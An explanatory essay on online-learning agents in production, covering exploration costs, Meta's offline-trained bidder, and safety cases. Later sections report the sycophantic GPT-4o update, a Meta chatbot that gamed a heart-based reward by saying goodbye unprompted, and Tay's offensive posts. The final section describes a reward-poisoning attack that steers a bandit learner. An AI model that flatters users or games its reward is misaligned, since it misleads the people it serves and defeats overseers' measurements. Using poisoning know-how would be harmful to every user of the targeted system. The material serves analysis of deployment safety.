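# Why production systems rarely deploy online-learning agents, and what safety case could be made for doing so

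## What an online-learning agent is, and how rare it is in production

An online-learning agent is software that makes decisions for real users and keeps changing its decision rule based on how those decisions turn out. Some recommender systems, web-page optimisers and ride-hailing dispatchers work this way. Most companies instead train a decision rule, test it, release it, and leave it unchanged until they have tested a replacement. "Online" refers to learning during live use, so a program can run on the internet without learning online.

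Suppose a news site has two headlines for the same story. When a visitor arrives, the site has a little information about the situation (phone or laptop, morning or evening) and can take one of two actions, showing headline A or showing headline B. A click earns a reward of 1 and no click earns 0. The site's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. One policy is to show A on phones and B on laptops. Another is to show A to nine visitors in ten, chosen at random, and B to the rest. If an editor chooses one of these policies and it stays the same until the next tested release, the site has a frozen policy.

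A learner is the procedure that turns the record of past situations, actions and rewards into the next policy. A very simple one would recompute both headlines' click rates after every visit, then show the current leader to 90% of visitors and the other headline to the remaining 10%. That 10% is exploration, in which the site shows the headline that looks worse to learn more about it.

Exploration matters because early results can mislead. Suppose readers click on A 5% of the time and on B 6% of the time, but in the first 100 showings of each, A happens to get seven clicks and B four. A site that always showed the leader would pick A and probably never show B again, because A's measured rate would fall towards its true 5% and stay above B's measured 4%. With 10% exploration, B's measured rate recovers, and if clicks arrive at their average rates, B takes the lead after about 1,400 more visitors.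 From then on, exploration loses the site roughly one click per thousand visitors, since a tenth of them see the headline with the click rate one percentage point lower.

Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit, after "one-armed bandit", a slang name for a slot machine. Each choice earns a reward and is assumed not to affect later situations. Reinforcement learning is the wider field, which also covers problems where choices do affect later situations. For example, a ride-hailing company that sends a driver to the airport has one fewer driver downtown ten minutes later.

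### Policies and learners

Tang, Frujeri and colleagues (2022) distinguish a policy from a learner in *Towards Data-Driven Offline Simulations for Online Reinforcement Learning*. A policy π is a function that takes an observation and returns a probability for each possible action, while a learner L is a function that takes a history and returns a policy. The history h_t lists, in order, each observation, action, reward and next observation up to step t. The policy used at step t is π_t = L(h_t).

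L itself can be a fixed piece of code that engineers have read line by line, but the policies it produces change, and Tang and colleagues point out that the sequence π_1, π_2, and so on is "not known in advance". Each policy depends on a history that includes both chance events, such as who happened to click, and the consequences of the agent's own earlier choices. A few lucky clicks can send two copies of the same headline learner in opposite directions for a while. A policy tested on Monday may no longer be running on Tuesday.

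The boundary is less clear for a language model with frozen weights, because its behavior also changes as a conversation grows. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which argues that deployed agents should keep learning, allows that this could in principle count as a form of continual learning and leaves open how far it can go. Only the model's input changes, and that change usually disappears when the conversation ends.

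### Four ways to update a policy

The simplest arrangement is a frozen policy with no schedule for replacing it.

In batch retraining, a company trains a new version of a model on a schedule, using data it has collected, and tests it before replacing the old one. DeepStock, which decides how much stock to reorder for Alibaba's Tmall shopping site, gets a new policy roughly every six weeks from the latest ninety days of data, according to Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. Machine-learning engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) described validating a model before full deployment, monitoring its inputs and predictions afterwards, and in some cases keeping an older version ready to take over. According to *When to Retrain* (2026), industrial retraining pipelines take hours to days from end to end, and companies pick fixed schedules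 because they are predictable. The study also found that when the pipeline is slow, a fixed schedule works better than retraining in reaction to a detected change.

A company can shorten the retraining cycle to a day or an hour and still keep a release gate, a set of tests that every new version must pass before it serves users. Facebook's Horizon platform, where one policy decides whether to send or drop a notification, comes close to this. Rawat describes daily retraining and several statistical estimators that score a candidate policy on recorded data before a live test.

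Without a gate, each update takes effect as soon as the learner has computed it. The headline site works this way, and the dispatcher at the ride-hailing company DiDi seems to as well. The dispatcher recalculates the value of having a driver in each location every ten seconds, which is too often to test each new set of values in an experiment, so protection has to come from the rest of the system. At DiDi, the learned values are one term in a formula, and a conventional matching program still assigns the drivers.

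A release is gated if it has to pass a test before going live, whether releases happen hourly or weekly. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is itself a learning rule, but they distinguish systems by whether a human or the agent decides when to update. That may well be the right distinction if the concern is performance lost between updates. For safety, the gate seems more important, because a passed test is evidence about the exact version that users will get.

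### Models that predict and agents that explore

Continuously trained advertising and recommendation models are hard to classify as online-learning agents. A click model estimates how likely a given visitor is to click a given ad, and a company can train it on new clicks within hours or minutes, with or without a gate. Its update schedule resembles an online learner's, but the model only predicts. Another part of the system, such as an auction, picks the ad, and nothing in the model's training leads the system to show an ad to learn about it.

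The distinction isn't sharp, though, because the predictions influence which ads appear, and only the ads that appear produce clicks to train on. The predictor and selection rule together form a loop much like the headline site with its exploration switched off, and the loop can get stuck in the same way. YouTube's engineers faced a version of this problem in a system that nominates videos for a separate program to rank. Rawat explains that a learner trained naively on the logs tends to keep recommending whatever earlier recommenders showed most. The engineers therefore reweighted the logged choices to cancel that bias. They also randomised recommendations for 5% of traffic. Training on data from that traffic raised viewing time by 0.07%, compared with training only on logs without randomisation.

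The YouTube system trained continuously on data less than a day old, and it also explored, which makes it an online-learning agent, unlike a click model on its own. Exploration adds to the safety question because the agent will sometimes, by design, take an action it estimates to be worse, so somebody has to decide beforehand which actions it may try.

### How rare is live learning?

Nobody seems to have counted how many production systems use online-learning agents. Tang and colleagues wrote in 2022, without giving figures, that it was "still uncommon" to deploy a dynamically learning agent, because people perceive it as unsafe. Most of them worked at Microsoft, which was selling a live-learning service at the time, so their remark deserves some weight as an informed impression.

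Lyft's engineers had a similar impression. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) calls such implementations rare "in critical operational systems". They also describe their own ride-matching algorithm, which Lyft rolled out in 2021, as to their knowledge the first full-scale industry deployment of online reinforcement learning. That looks too strong, unless "online" means updates within seconds or minutes. In 2015 China Lodging Group, a Chinese budget hotel chain, piloted an agent that set the average room discount in five Shanghai hotels. By Rawat's account, the agent updated its estimates every day from the previous night's bookings and, with a small probability, tried a random discount at most one step away from the current best. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8% relative to a weighted mix of comparison hotels, and the chain adopted the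 system. Azagirre and colleagues' narrower claim, that theirs was the first documented ride-matching algorithm to learn in real time, is easier to accept.

Behdin and colleagues argue that most deployed reinforcement learning follows what they call a train-then-fix pattern. Their examples are programs that played backgammon, Go and Dota 2, a racing-game driver, and controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors. Several of these were matches or demonstrations with little need to adapt afterwards, so they are weak evidence about commercial practice. The paper's list of exceptions may be better evidence, because Behdin and colleagues want to show that continual learning works in the real world, yet they analyse only two commercial successes, Lyft and the code-completion tool Cursor Tab.

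Online-learning agents are rare in production partly because reinforcement learning of any kind is rare there. Outside games, robotics and language models, Rawat finds few applications and fewer with adequate documentation, nearly all from a handful of very large technology companies. Frequent updating is not unusual within that small group. YouTube, Facebook's notifications, DiDi, the hotel chain and a trial of building-cooling controllers all updated at least daily. But companies tend to publish their more novel systems, so frequent updating is probably less common overall than in this group.

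*ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (Zimelewicz, Kalinowski et al., 2024) offers indirect evidence of how rare online learning is. It reports a survey, conducted in early 2022, of people who build machine-learning systems. About 71% of the 168 who answered the relevant question said their organisations did not follow MLOps practices, which automate the release and upkeep of models. The question gave an automated retraining pipeline as its example. A third of respondents to another question said that fewer than a fifth of their deployed models had any monitoring. An organisation in that position is unlikely to be running a live learner, or at least to be running one well. The sample drew heavily on the researchers' partner companies and on Brazil.

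For a more recent study, *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams in 2025 that had deployed agents built on language models. Fourteen used off-the-shelf models with no further training of the weights, and only one used a model trained with reinforcement learning. Teams said tuned models are brittle because the costly training has to be repeated when the provider upgrades the underlying model. The study did not measure live learning, but a team that never alters a model's weights cannot be updating them from live results, so at most six of the 20 could have been doing so.

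### Bandits for sale

Marketing departments can buy live learning for ordinary websites. Bandit methods had been used successfully to optimise web experiences for a decade when *Productization Challenges of Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) appeared, and several companies sell them as a standard feature in 2026. Statsig's *Contextual Bandit* page describes models that retrain hourly and suggests using them to choose between a discount coupon and free shipping for each shopper. Statsig trains a separate model for each variant, according to its *Contextual Bandit Methodology*.

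Optimizely sells two kinds of bandit. Its plain multi-armed bandit, which looks for the single best variant for all visitors, also updates hourly, according to Optimizely's *Maximize lift with multi-armed bandit optimizations*. The contextual kind picks a winner for each visitor based on that visitor's attributes, according to the company's *Contextual bandits FAQ*. Sitecore uses Thompson sampling, according to its *Understanding multi-armed bandit calculations*. In general, Thompson sampling shows each variant to a share of visitors that roughly matches the variant's probability of being the best, given the data so far, so it explores less as evidence accumulates.

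Microsoft has been leaving this market. Its contextual-bandit service, Personalizer, stopped accepting new set-ups on 20 September 2023, and Microsoft's *Personalizer documentation* gives 1 October 2026 as the retirement date. In *Alternative to Azure Personalizer AI service*, a customer named Thevaril, who had been using it to fill a "Recommended articles" section, asked what could replace it. At least four rivals still document comparable products, so the retirement is weak evidence about demand.

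These services are real counterexamples to the claim that online learning is rare, but they are easy ones. A person has written every headline or coupon in advance, and there are few to choose from. Kameleoon's *Contextual bandits* page, for example, gives a maximum of five variations, including the original. A mistake usually means that too many visitors see the weaker option for a few hours. Live learning looks rare where an agent's choices change the situations that follow or where a bad choice has serious consequences, which are also the settings where a company would need to justify it.

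### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators and operators in industries such as nuclear power and rail have long relied on safety cases. The claim specifies what will hold and under what conditions. For the headline learner, it might be that the program will show only headlines an editor has approved and will not leave the site with a badly depressed click rate for more than an hour. The supporting argument is that the program can select only from the approved list, and that a monitor switches the site to a fallback policy, here one fixed headline, when clicks drop too far. The evidence could be a code review for the list and trial runs with simulated drops for the monitor. For a frozen policy, much of the evidence can come from testing the policy that users will meet. A learner's later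 policies do not exist yet when someone has to approve it, so the evidence has to be about the learning procedure and the limits around it.

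## An advertising bidder trained offline: the practical reasons to freeze a policy

Meta's bidding program made a decision every minute for each advertising campaign and received a steady stream of results, which is most of what an online-learning agent needs. Meta's engineers still trained its replacement offline, on recorded data, and released it as a frozen policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (Korenkevych, Cheng et al., 2023) explains how and why.

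### What the bidder decides

An advertiser gives Meta a budget and a period in which to spend it. Advertisers compete in auctions for each chance to show someone an ad. Thousands of these auctions run every second, so a program owned by Meta bids for each advertiser, using the advertiser's money. If it bids too high, the budget runs out early and the campaign misses later opportunities. If it bids too low, some of the budget goes unspent.

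Once a minute the program computes one number per campaign. The campaign may enter hundreds or thousands of auctions in that minute, and in each one the auction system sets the bid by multiplying that number by the estimated chance that the viewer will do what the advertiser wants, such as buy a product. The reward is the total value of the auctions the campaign wins. Each bid changes how much budget remains for later, so the problem is not a contextual bandit.

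The existing policy was a formula with a couple of dozen adjustable numbers. Korenkevych and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simpler feedback rule:

a_t = a_(t−1) + K_p · e_t + K_i · (e_0 + e_1 + … + e_t)

Here a_t is the bid level at minute t, and e_t is an error, such as the share of opportunities already gone minus the share of budget already spent. If spending lags, the bid rises. K_p sets how strongly the bid responds to the current error, and K_i sets how strongly it responds to the accumulated error. Training changes only numbers like K_p and K_i, so the rule keeps a form that advertisers can understand.

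### How Meta learned without a live learner

Korenkevych and colleagues judged it unsafe to deploy an under-trained agent "even on a small fraction of traffic". They write that at a large enough scale, a slightly worse policy can lose a company millions of dollars within hours, and that advertisers whose campaigns suffer will be unhappy. Restricting the agent to 1% of traffic cuts the loss a hundredfold, but at a very large business this still puts a lot of other people's money at risk.

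They therefore added a little exploration to the existing formula. For each decision they multiplied the formula's bid by 1 + ε, where ε was a random number with a standard deviation of 0.05, cut off at ±0.5. About two-thirds of bids stayed within 5% of the formula's bid. They multiplied because bids vary by several orders of magnitude, so a fixed amount of noise would swamp small bids and barely affect large ones. Even this much exploration reduced performance by about 0.5%, close to the most they could accept for two weeks on a fraction of traffic. It produced full records of about 200,000 campaigns, or 1.2 billion one-minute decisions.

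The training program had two parts. An "actor" chose bids, using the formula for its average bid and a small neural network for the spread around it. A "critic", also a neural network, estimated how much value a campaign would collect after a given bid. Training fitted the critic to the records, then adjusted the formula's numbers slightly to favour bids with high estimates.

A critic can badly overestimate the value of bids that are missing from the records, and the actor will then move towards them. To prevent this, the engineers used conservative Q-learning, which penalises the critic's estimates for unfamiliar bids. Only a live test could show how good a given version was, so they used an internal simulator to choose the weight that sets the penalty's strength. Performance swung abruptly during training when the weight was small, and the policy hardly changed when it was 1.0. At 0.1,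 the simulated gain stayed above 0.5% after 400,000 training steps, so any later version would have been a reasonable candidate.

The engineers then trained on the real records with that weight, threw away both neural networks, and released only the old formula with new numbers.

Meta ran two A/B tests, which compare two versions on separate shares of live traffic. Each lasted a week and covered about 50 billion ad showings. Before the launch, the tuned formula beat the old one by 0.17% on Meta's main performance metric, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05% to 0.30%. After the launch, with the old formula as the test version, the tuned one was 0.16% ahead (0.03% to 0.27%). The tuned formula also raised revenue in both tests.

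This is good evidence that the tuned formula was better, though the gain was about a third of what the simulator had suggested. Neither test included a live learner, so the results don't show how much Meta gave up by freezing the policy. Korenkevych and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only find policies that the old formula can express, and that offline training is reliable only for policies fairly close to the one that produced the data.

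### What exploration costs

The hourly cost of exploration is the number of decisions per hour, times the share explored, times the average loss on each explored decision. Take an invented platform with 12 million bidding decisions an hour, 5% of them exploratory, and an average loss of a fifth of a cent:

12,000,000 × 0.05 × $0.002 = $1,200 per hour

Two weeks of this cost about $400,000 and a year costs about $10.5 million, which a company can budget for. But if a bad update loses ten cents on every decision, the platform loses $1.2 million an hour, which is the kind of loss the Meta engineers feared.

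Meta's real percentages allow a rougher comparison, if both measure about the same thing. Exploration caused a 0.5% loss and the tuning a 0.17% gain, so exploring permanently on all traffic would have lost about three times what the tuning gained. On 5% of traffic, the overall loss would have been 0.025%. The loss is therefore more a reason to limit exploration to a small share of traffic than to rule it out.

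Pinterest now limits its learner to adjusting each campaign's feedback rule. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (Zhou, Loh and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that picks one of nine settings for the rule each day and keeps it fixed for 24 hours. The nine settings come from making each of two numbers, equivalent to K_p and K_i, slightly lower, unchanged or slightly higher. A separate part of each campaign's budget goes to settings chosen at random, so the exploratory bids can spend only that part.

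In a seven-day A/B test, the system cut the cost per click by 0.25% while revenue stayed about flat. Over the next two months, the cost was 0.7% to 1% lower than in a small group left on the default settings, but Zhou and colleagues did not test that difference for significance. Pinterest retrains the learner periodically and seems to use the output of each training run directly in the daily choice of settings, which is closer to live learning than Meta's bidder was. If so, the protection comes mostly from the limit of nine permitted settings rather than from a release gate.

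Avoiding exploration can also limit how much a bidder improves. *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration* (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies bidders that start from the narrow records left by cautious past strategies. A bidder repeatedly retrained on its own output improved at first, then stalled well below the level that broader data made possible. A version that deliberately sought out unusual bidding patterns overtook the broad-data baseline within three rounds. These were benchmark results, so they don't show what such exploration would cost in live auctions.

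### Slow rewards, faults and rollback

Bidding rewards arrive quickly but are poor guides in the short run, because a bidder that wins many auctions on Monday can run out of budget by Thursday. The gain from a better policy can also be tiny compared with the noise. Meta needed a week and 50 billion ad showings to measure its gain to within about 0.13 percentage points either way. If days are independent and equally noisy, a single day would have given a margin of about 0.33 points, too wide to tell a 0.17% gain from a loss.

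A live learner that updates hourly has to act on even weaker evidence. It can average over several weeks, but then it adapts about as slowly as scheduled retraining and loses much of its advantage.

Faults are also harder to reproduce when the policy keeps changing. Suppose an advertiser complains about a wild bid at 3:17. If the policy is a frozen formula, an engineer can enter the logged inputs and get the same bid. With a live learner, the engineer also needs the policy's exact parameters at 3:17, and explaining those parameters requires the history up to that point, including the random exploration. Zhou and colleagues warn that failures of neural bidding policies are hard to diagnose and fix quickly, and that the lost revenue may be unrecoverable. Their warning applies to frozen networks too, but live updating makes diagnosis harder.

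Engineers can easily roll back Meta's formula to an earlier version by restoring a couple of dozen old numbers. With an online learner, restoring yesterday's policy may not help if an hour of corrupted data has entered the history, because the learner can compute the same bad policy again from the same records. Engineers have to remove the corrupted data, and perhaps also the data that the bad policy then generated.

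Behdin and colleagues, who favour continual learning, advise companies to treat saved copies of a model as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts" and to keep a fallback policy. The fallback gives the company something safe to run in the meantime, but someone still has to decide which history the learner should restart from.

Practising engineers seem to care a lot about versions. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of the interviews behind *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, which were with 18 engineers at different companies. It lists speed, visibility and versioning as three qualities of successful deployments. Many of the engineers released changes to growing shares of users, with a person approving each stage. They liked to automate regular retraining to protect against drift, but found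 it a burden because someone had to keep watching the data. A model retrained on bad data makes unreliable predictions from then on.

These interviews covered machine learning in general. There is little direct evidence about why teams avoid live learning. Morovati, Tambon and colleagues (2023) categorized 927 posts about deep reinforcement learning from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and checked the categories with 59 developers. Haj Yahmed, Abbassi and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, used the same site to study deployment problems and said the field had paid deployment little attention. Both studies examine the difficulty of building or deploying these systems, not whether to freeze them.

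### Other teams' systems and repeated tests

Machine-learning engineers have a saying, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", which Shankar and colleagues trace to earlier work at Google. Even changing a default input from 0 to −1 can drastically alter a system's behavior. When one team releases a new frozen policy, other teams can at least link a sudden change in their own metrics to the release date, which they can't do with an agent that updates every hour.

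In an auction, changing how one customer bids also affects other customers. Rawat describes an Alibaba bidder that engineers trained in a simulator because they could not try random bids in live auctions. For ten advertisers with no keywords in common, it raised purchases per unit of cost by 35%. For a thousand advertisers competing with each other, the gain was only 6%. Rewarding each advertiser's agent partly for the group's total purchases raised the gain to 13%. The two trials involved different advertisers, so competition may not explain the whole drop, but a test on a few campaigns is a weak guide to what happens when every campaign's bidder changes at once.

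Teams have to share the time available for retesting. At Meta, many teams competed for A/B test slots, which limited how many variations the bidding engineers could try. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) reports that the whole field lacks an accurate way to evaluate bidding policies offline and faces high costs in evaluating them live. A policy that updates hourly would go through 168 versions in a week-long test, so the result would describe the learner's average performance over that week, not the final version's.

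### The nine challenges and the deployment record

Several of these reasons were familiar by 2019, when Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, listed nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulators:

1. training from fixed logs of another policy's decisions
2. learning on the real system from few samples
3. large, continuous ranges of situations and actions
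4. safety limits that the system should rarely or never break
5. conditions that are partly hidden or that change
6. rewards that are unclear or that combine several aims
7. operators who want explanations
8. the need to respond in real time
9. delays in sensing, acting or reward

The Meta case supports several of them. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that exploratory actions "do not come for free" on a real system, that a recommender's true reward may take weeks to arrive, and that people need to understand errors afterwards. They also note that a system's owners usually demand some minimum performance before they let a new policy run on it, which favours training on logs first. But a frozen policy also has to respond in real time and handle large ranges of actions, so those items on the list are not reasons to freeze, and changing conditions are a reason not to. The list omits rollback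 and the effects on other teams, which become pressing only once a policy is part of a larger business.

Companies have since put reinforcement learning into production mostly by limiting what it controls. In the cases Rawat reviews, the learner usually controls one narrow component within an existing system, and the gains in live comparisons range from a fraction of a percent to a few percent. Rawat found no confirmed production system that uses conservative Q-learning as a standalone controller without constraints. The survey's warning signs include rare decisions, logs that omit the probability of each action, and the possibility of a single irreversible mistake with no guardrail to prevent it.

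This pattern fits systems that update daily as well as frozen ones. It explains why companies limit what a learner can do, but it is a weaker reason to stop the learner from learning within those limits.

### The argument that frozen policies decay

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) predicted that companies would begin with offline learning because it carries less risk, and warned that changes in the environment would then become a bigger concern. Behdin and colleagues think this concern is serious enough to reverse the usual practice. They argue that the best agents never stop learning in what they call measurable deployment, where an agent cannot find the best possible policy with its capacity and resources but still receives a reward signal after release. This argument applies to an ad bidder, but not to a checkers program that has solved the game.

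They give four sources of change:

- **The agent's own actions.** A recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of video may change what its users like.
- **Outside conditions.** Seasons turn, markets shift and hardware wears out.
- **Goals.** A company or regulator may change what it wants from the system.
- **Novelty.** Situations arise that were absent from training, including rare disasters.

All four could affect a bidder, but not all of them call for live learning. If Meta decides to value a different kind of sale, a live learner will keep pursuing the old reward until a person changes it. Large changes may also need a redesign. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of systems that intervene in people's lives, argues that major shifts require online learning but also require people to add or remove actions and data sources, retrain offline and redeploy. In a rare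 disaster, a learner may get very few examples before the damage is done.

Behdin and colleagues demonstrate decay with a simulated pendulum. An agent applies torque to a hinged rod to swing it upright and hold it there. In the rusting version, they add a term −b_t · ω_t to the equation for the rod's motion, where ω_t is the rod's angular velocity and b_t is the hinge's friction coefficient, which grows roughly with the square of time. The reward is always negative and gets closer to zero as the rod becomes more upright and still.

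One agent learned continually through a single episode of 250,000 steps, with no resets. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of its policy and ran the copy without further updates. On the ordinary pendulum, the frozen copies matched the learner once it had converged. On the rusting pendulum, they fell behind because the torques that worked at low friction were too weak later. The same trend appeared across 30 runs. Behdin and colleagues report learning curves without a summary score, and they acknowledge that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

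The experiment shows that a frozen policy can get worse when its environment changes steadily. But each saved copy appears to have replaced the previous one, which would make the frozen arm scheduled retraining at a single interval. The friction grew too fast for that interval, and saving a copy every 3,000 steps might have worked much better. Most of the reasons for freezing a policy also don't apply to the pendulum, since its reward is immediate and dropping the rod costs no one money.

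A frozen policy can still behave differently when its inputs change. Meta's formula responds every minute to how much budget remains, so if a rival's campaign pushes prices up, the bids can change while the formula stays the same. The pendulum agent's inputs were the rod's position and speed, with no direct measure of friction. How fast a frozen policy's performance declines depends partly on whether its inputs reflect changes in its environment.

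### Does scheduled retraining answer the argument?

Behdin and colleagues accept scheduled retraining as a learning rule, so their remaining objection is that the people in charge of it may retrain too late or without knowing enough. They suggest that a company ask whether the reward signal continues after release, whether performance falls without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. If all three answers are yes, they say, freezing the policy gives up performance.

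The third question matters most. Suppose, as an invented example, that a policy loses 0.1 percentage points of performance each week after release. The average loss is 0.3 points if the company retrains every six weeks and 0.05 if it retrains weekly. A company that already retrains weekly could therefore gain at most 0.05 points by removing the remaining delay, and it would have to weigh that gain against the risk of running untested versions.

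Daily retraining can improve a deployed policy, as it did for Facebook's notification system. According to Rawat, the new policy initially performed as well as the system it replaced, then improved as daily retraining shifted its data towards what the current version produced (on-policy data). For Meta's bidder, the tuned formula's advantage was about the same in the tests before and after launch. This gives no sign of rapid decay, but the confidence intervals are too wide to rule out slow decay.

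Behdin and colleagues also answer the safety objection by arguing that a fixed policy either degrades unsafely or needs human intervention, and that both carry risks. They are right, and a sudden market shock could also make a frozen bidder fail quickly. But gradual decay is less risky than a bad live update. If a frozen bidder loses a tenth of a point a week, its owners have time to notice and test a replacement, whereas a bad update can reach every campaign before anyone has looked at it.

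## Tay and the withdrawn GPT-4o update: chatbots changed by their users' reactions

A bad bidding update loses money, but a chatbot that learns the wrong lesson from its users can also insult people or encourage them to harm themselves. The best-known cases are Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in March 2016 within a day of launching it, and an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI began to withdraw in April 2025, three days after finishing the rollout. OpenAI's update was a batch release, and it is unclear how much Tay learned, if anything, although people often cite both as warnings about live learning.

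### What Tay learned

Microsoft launched Tay on a Wednesday and shut it down the next day, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). The bot, which imitated a chatty young American woman, posted more than 96,000 tweets, some praising Hitler or supporting genocide. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up" (The Washington Times, 2016). Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

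Microsoft did describe Tay as a learner. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) quotes an email in which the company called it a machine learning project and said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". On Tay's information page, Microsoft said it had built the bot from public data and material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. A spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

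None of these statements explains what changed inside Tay when it learned. It may have updated a statistical model or only stored users' phrases for later use. *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot* (2016), a commentary in MIT Technology Review, took the second view, arguing that Microsoft had designed the system to put users' text into its replies and tweets, and that cutting up and reassembling strings could hardly be called "learning". None of these accounts mentions a reward, and without one Tay was not an online-learning agent like the headline site.

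Tay would repeat a sentence when a user told it to "repeat after me", and a press report on Zeus News attributes many of its nastiest tweets to this kind of copying, which requires no learning. But copying doesn't explain all of Tay's replies. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Tay could have put that sentence together from users' tweets or from the data Microsoft collected before launch, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

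So the usual story that trolls taught Tay to be racist in a day is plausible but partly assumed. It is much clearer that Microsoft let strangers post words through Tay's public account with too little checking.

### How OpenAI came to release a flattering model

OpenAI published a far more detailed account of its own failure, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear. The model was GPT-4o, which ran ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

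OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, engineers tested many small changes separately, combined them and evaluated the result. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory.

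Each change had looked beneficial individually. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not publish an experiment that separates the causes, so it is unknown how much of the increase in sycophancy was due to user ratings.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on predicted ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

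frank: 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w

Training favours the flattering reply once w passes one third. Two changes that add 0.15 and 0.20 to w are each harmless alone, but together they bring w to 0.35, which is above that threshold.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process didn't test for it. Managers approved the update based on the evaluations and the A/B test, despite the testers' concerns, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

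The release and withdrawal took less than a week:

- **Thursday 24 April 2025:** OpenAI started the rollout.
- **Friday 25 April:** It finished the rollout and began watching early usage.
- **Sunday 27 April:** It concluded that the model was misbehaving and, late that night, changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.
- **Monday 28 April:** It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

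Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some releases, and promised to announce even subtle updates. It also said it would change how it uses feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

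### Why a batch update bears on live learning

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o, put it through a release gate and shipped it, so this was a failure of batch retraining, not of a model learning from each conversation as it happened. Anyone who argues that a gate makes learning from users safe has to explain why this one didn't work.

The A/B test seems to have missed the flattery mainly because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their approval produces a flattering model, which then passes a test of their approval. A live learner that uses ratings as its reward has the same weakness, and a dashboard of average ratings would show steady improvement while the model got worse.

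Batch release helped with the recovery because the model changed on a known date and OpenAI still had the old version. A live learner could have reached the same behavior through hundreds of small updates, none of which made a noticeable difference. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", a lesson that is hard to apply to a system that updates every hour.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines in more detail what happens when users' reactions become a reward. Engineers at Meta trained a model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart, as about one message in a thousand did. They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction carried in training, and tested them on live users, with at least a million prompts per version.

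| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who hadn't asked to leave, and a company that looked only at hearts would have chosen that version. This is a case of reward hacking, which Cursor has also seen in its live-trained coding models.

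An A/B test can still catch some failures of this kind. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's role-playing chatbots. Version 12 beat its rivals more than 70% of the time according to a model that predicted people's preferences, but live engagement fell, apparently in part because the bot overused emojis. The training had exploited errors in the preference model, which became clear when real users tried the bot. With GPT-4o, users seem to have liked the fault, at least at first, so collecting ratings from more of them might not have helped.

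### Poisoning: a few people steer what everyone gets

Users can also mislead a learner on purpose. In a poisoning attack, someone feeds it false data so that it behaves towards everybody as the attacker wants. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) proved that this can require very little manipulation of the data.

Their attacker sits between the users and a bandit learner and sees each action and its true reward, r⁰_t. She passes on an altered reward:

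r_t = r⁰_t − α_t

The attacker wants the learner to keep choosing an option that isn't the best. Whenever it tries another option, she lowers the reward just enough to keep that option's average reward below that of the one she wants chosen. The learner soon tries the others less and less, so she rarely has to change a reward.

Over T rounds, the learner picks the attacker's option T − o(T) times, so the share of rounds in which it picks anything else shrinks toward zero as T grows. The attacker's total alterations grow only in proportion to log T, so they roughly double when the number of rounds rises from 10,000 to 100 million. In a simulation with two options, the learner chose the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it.

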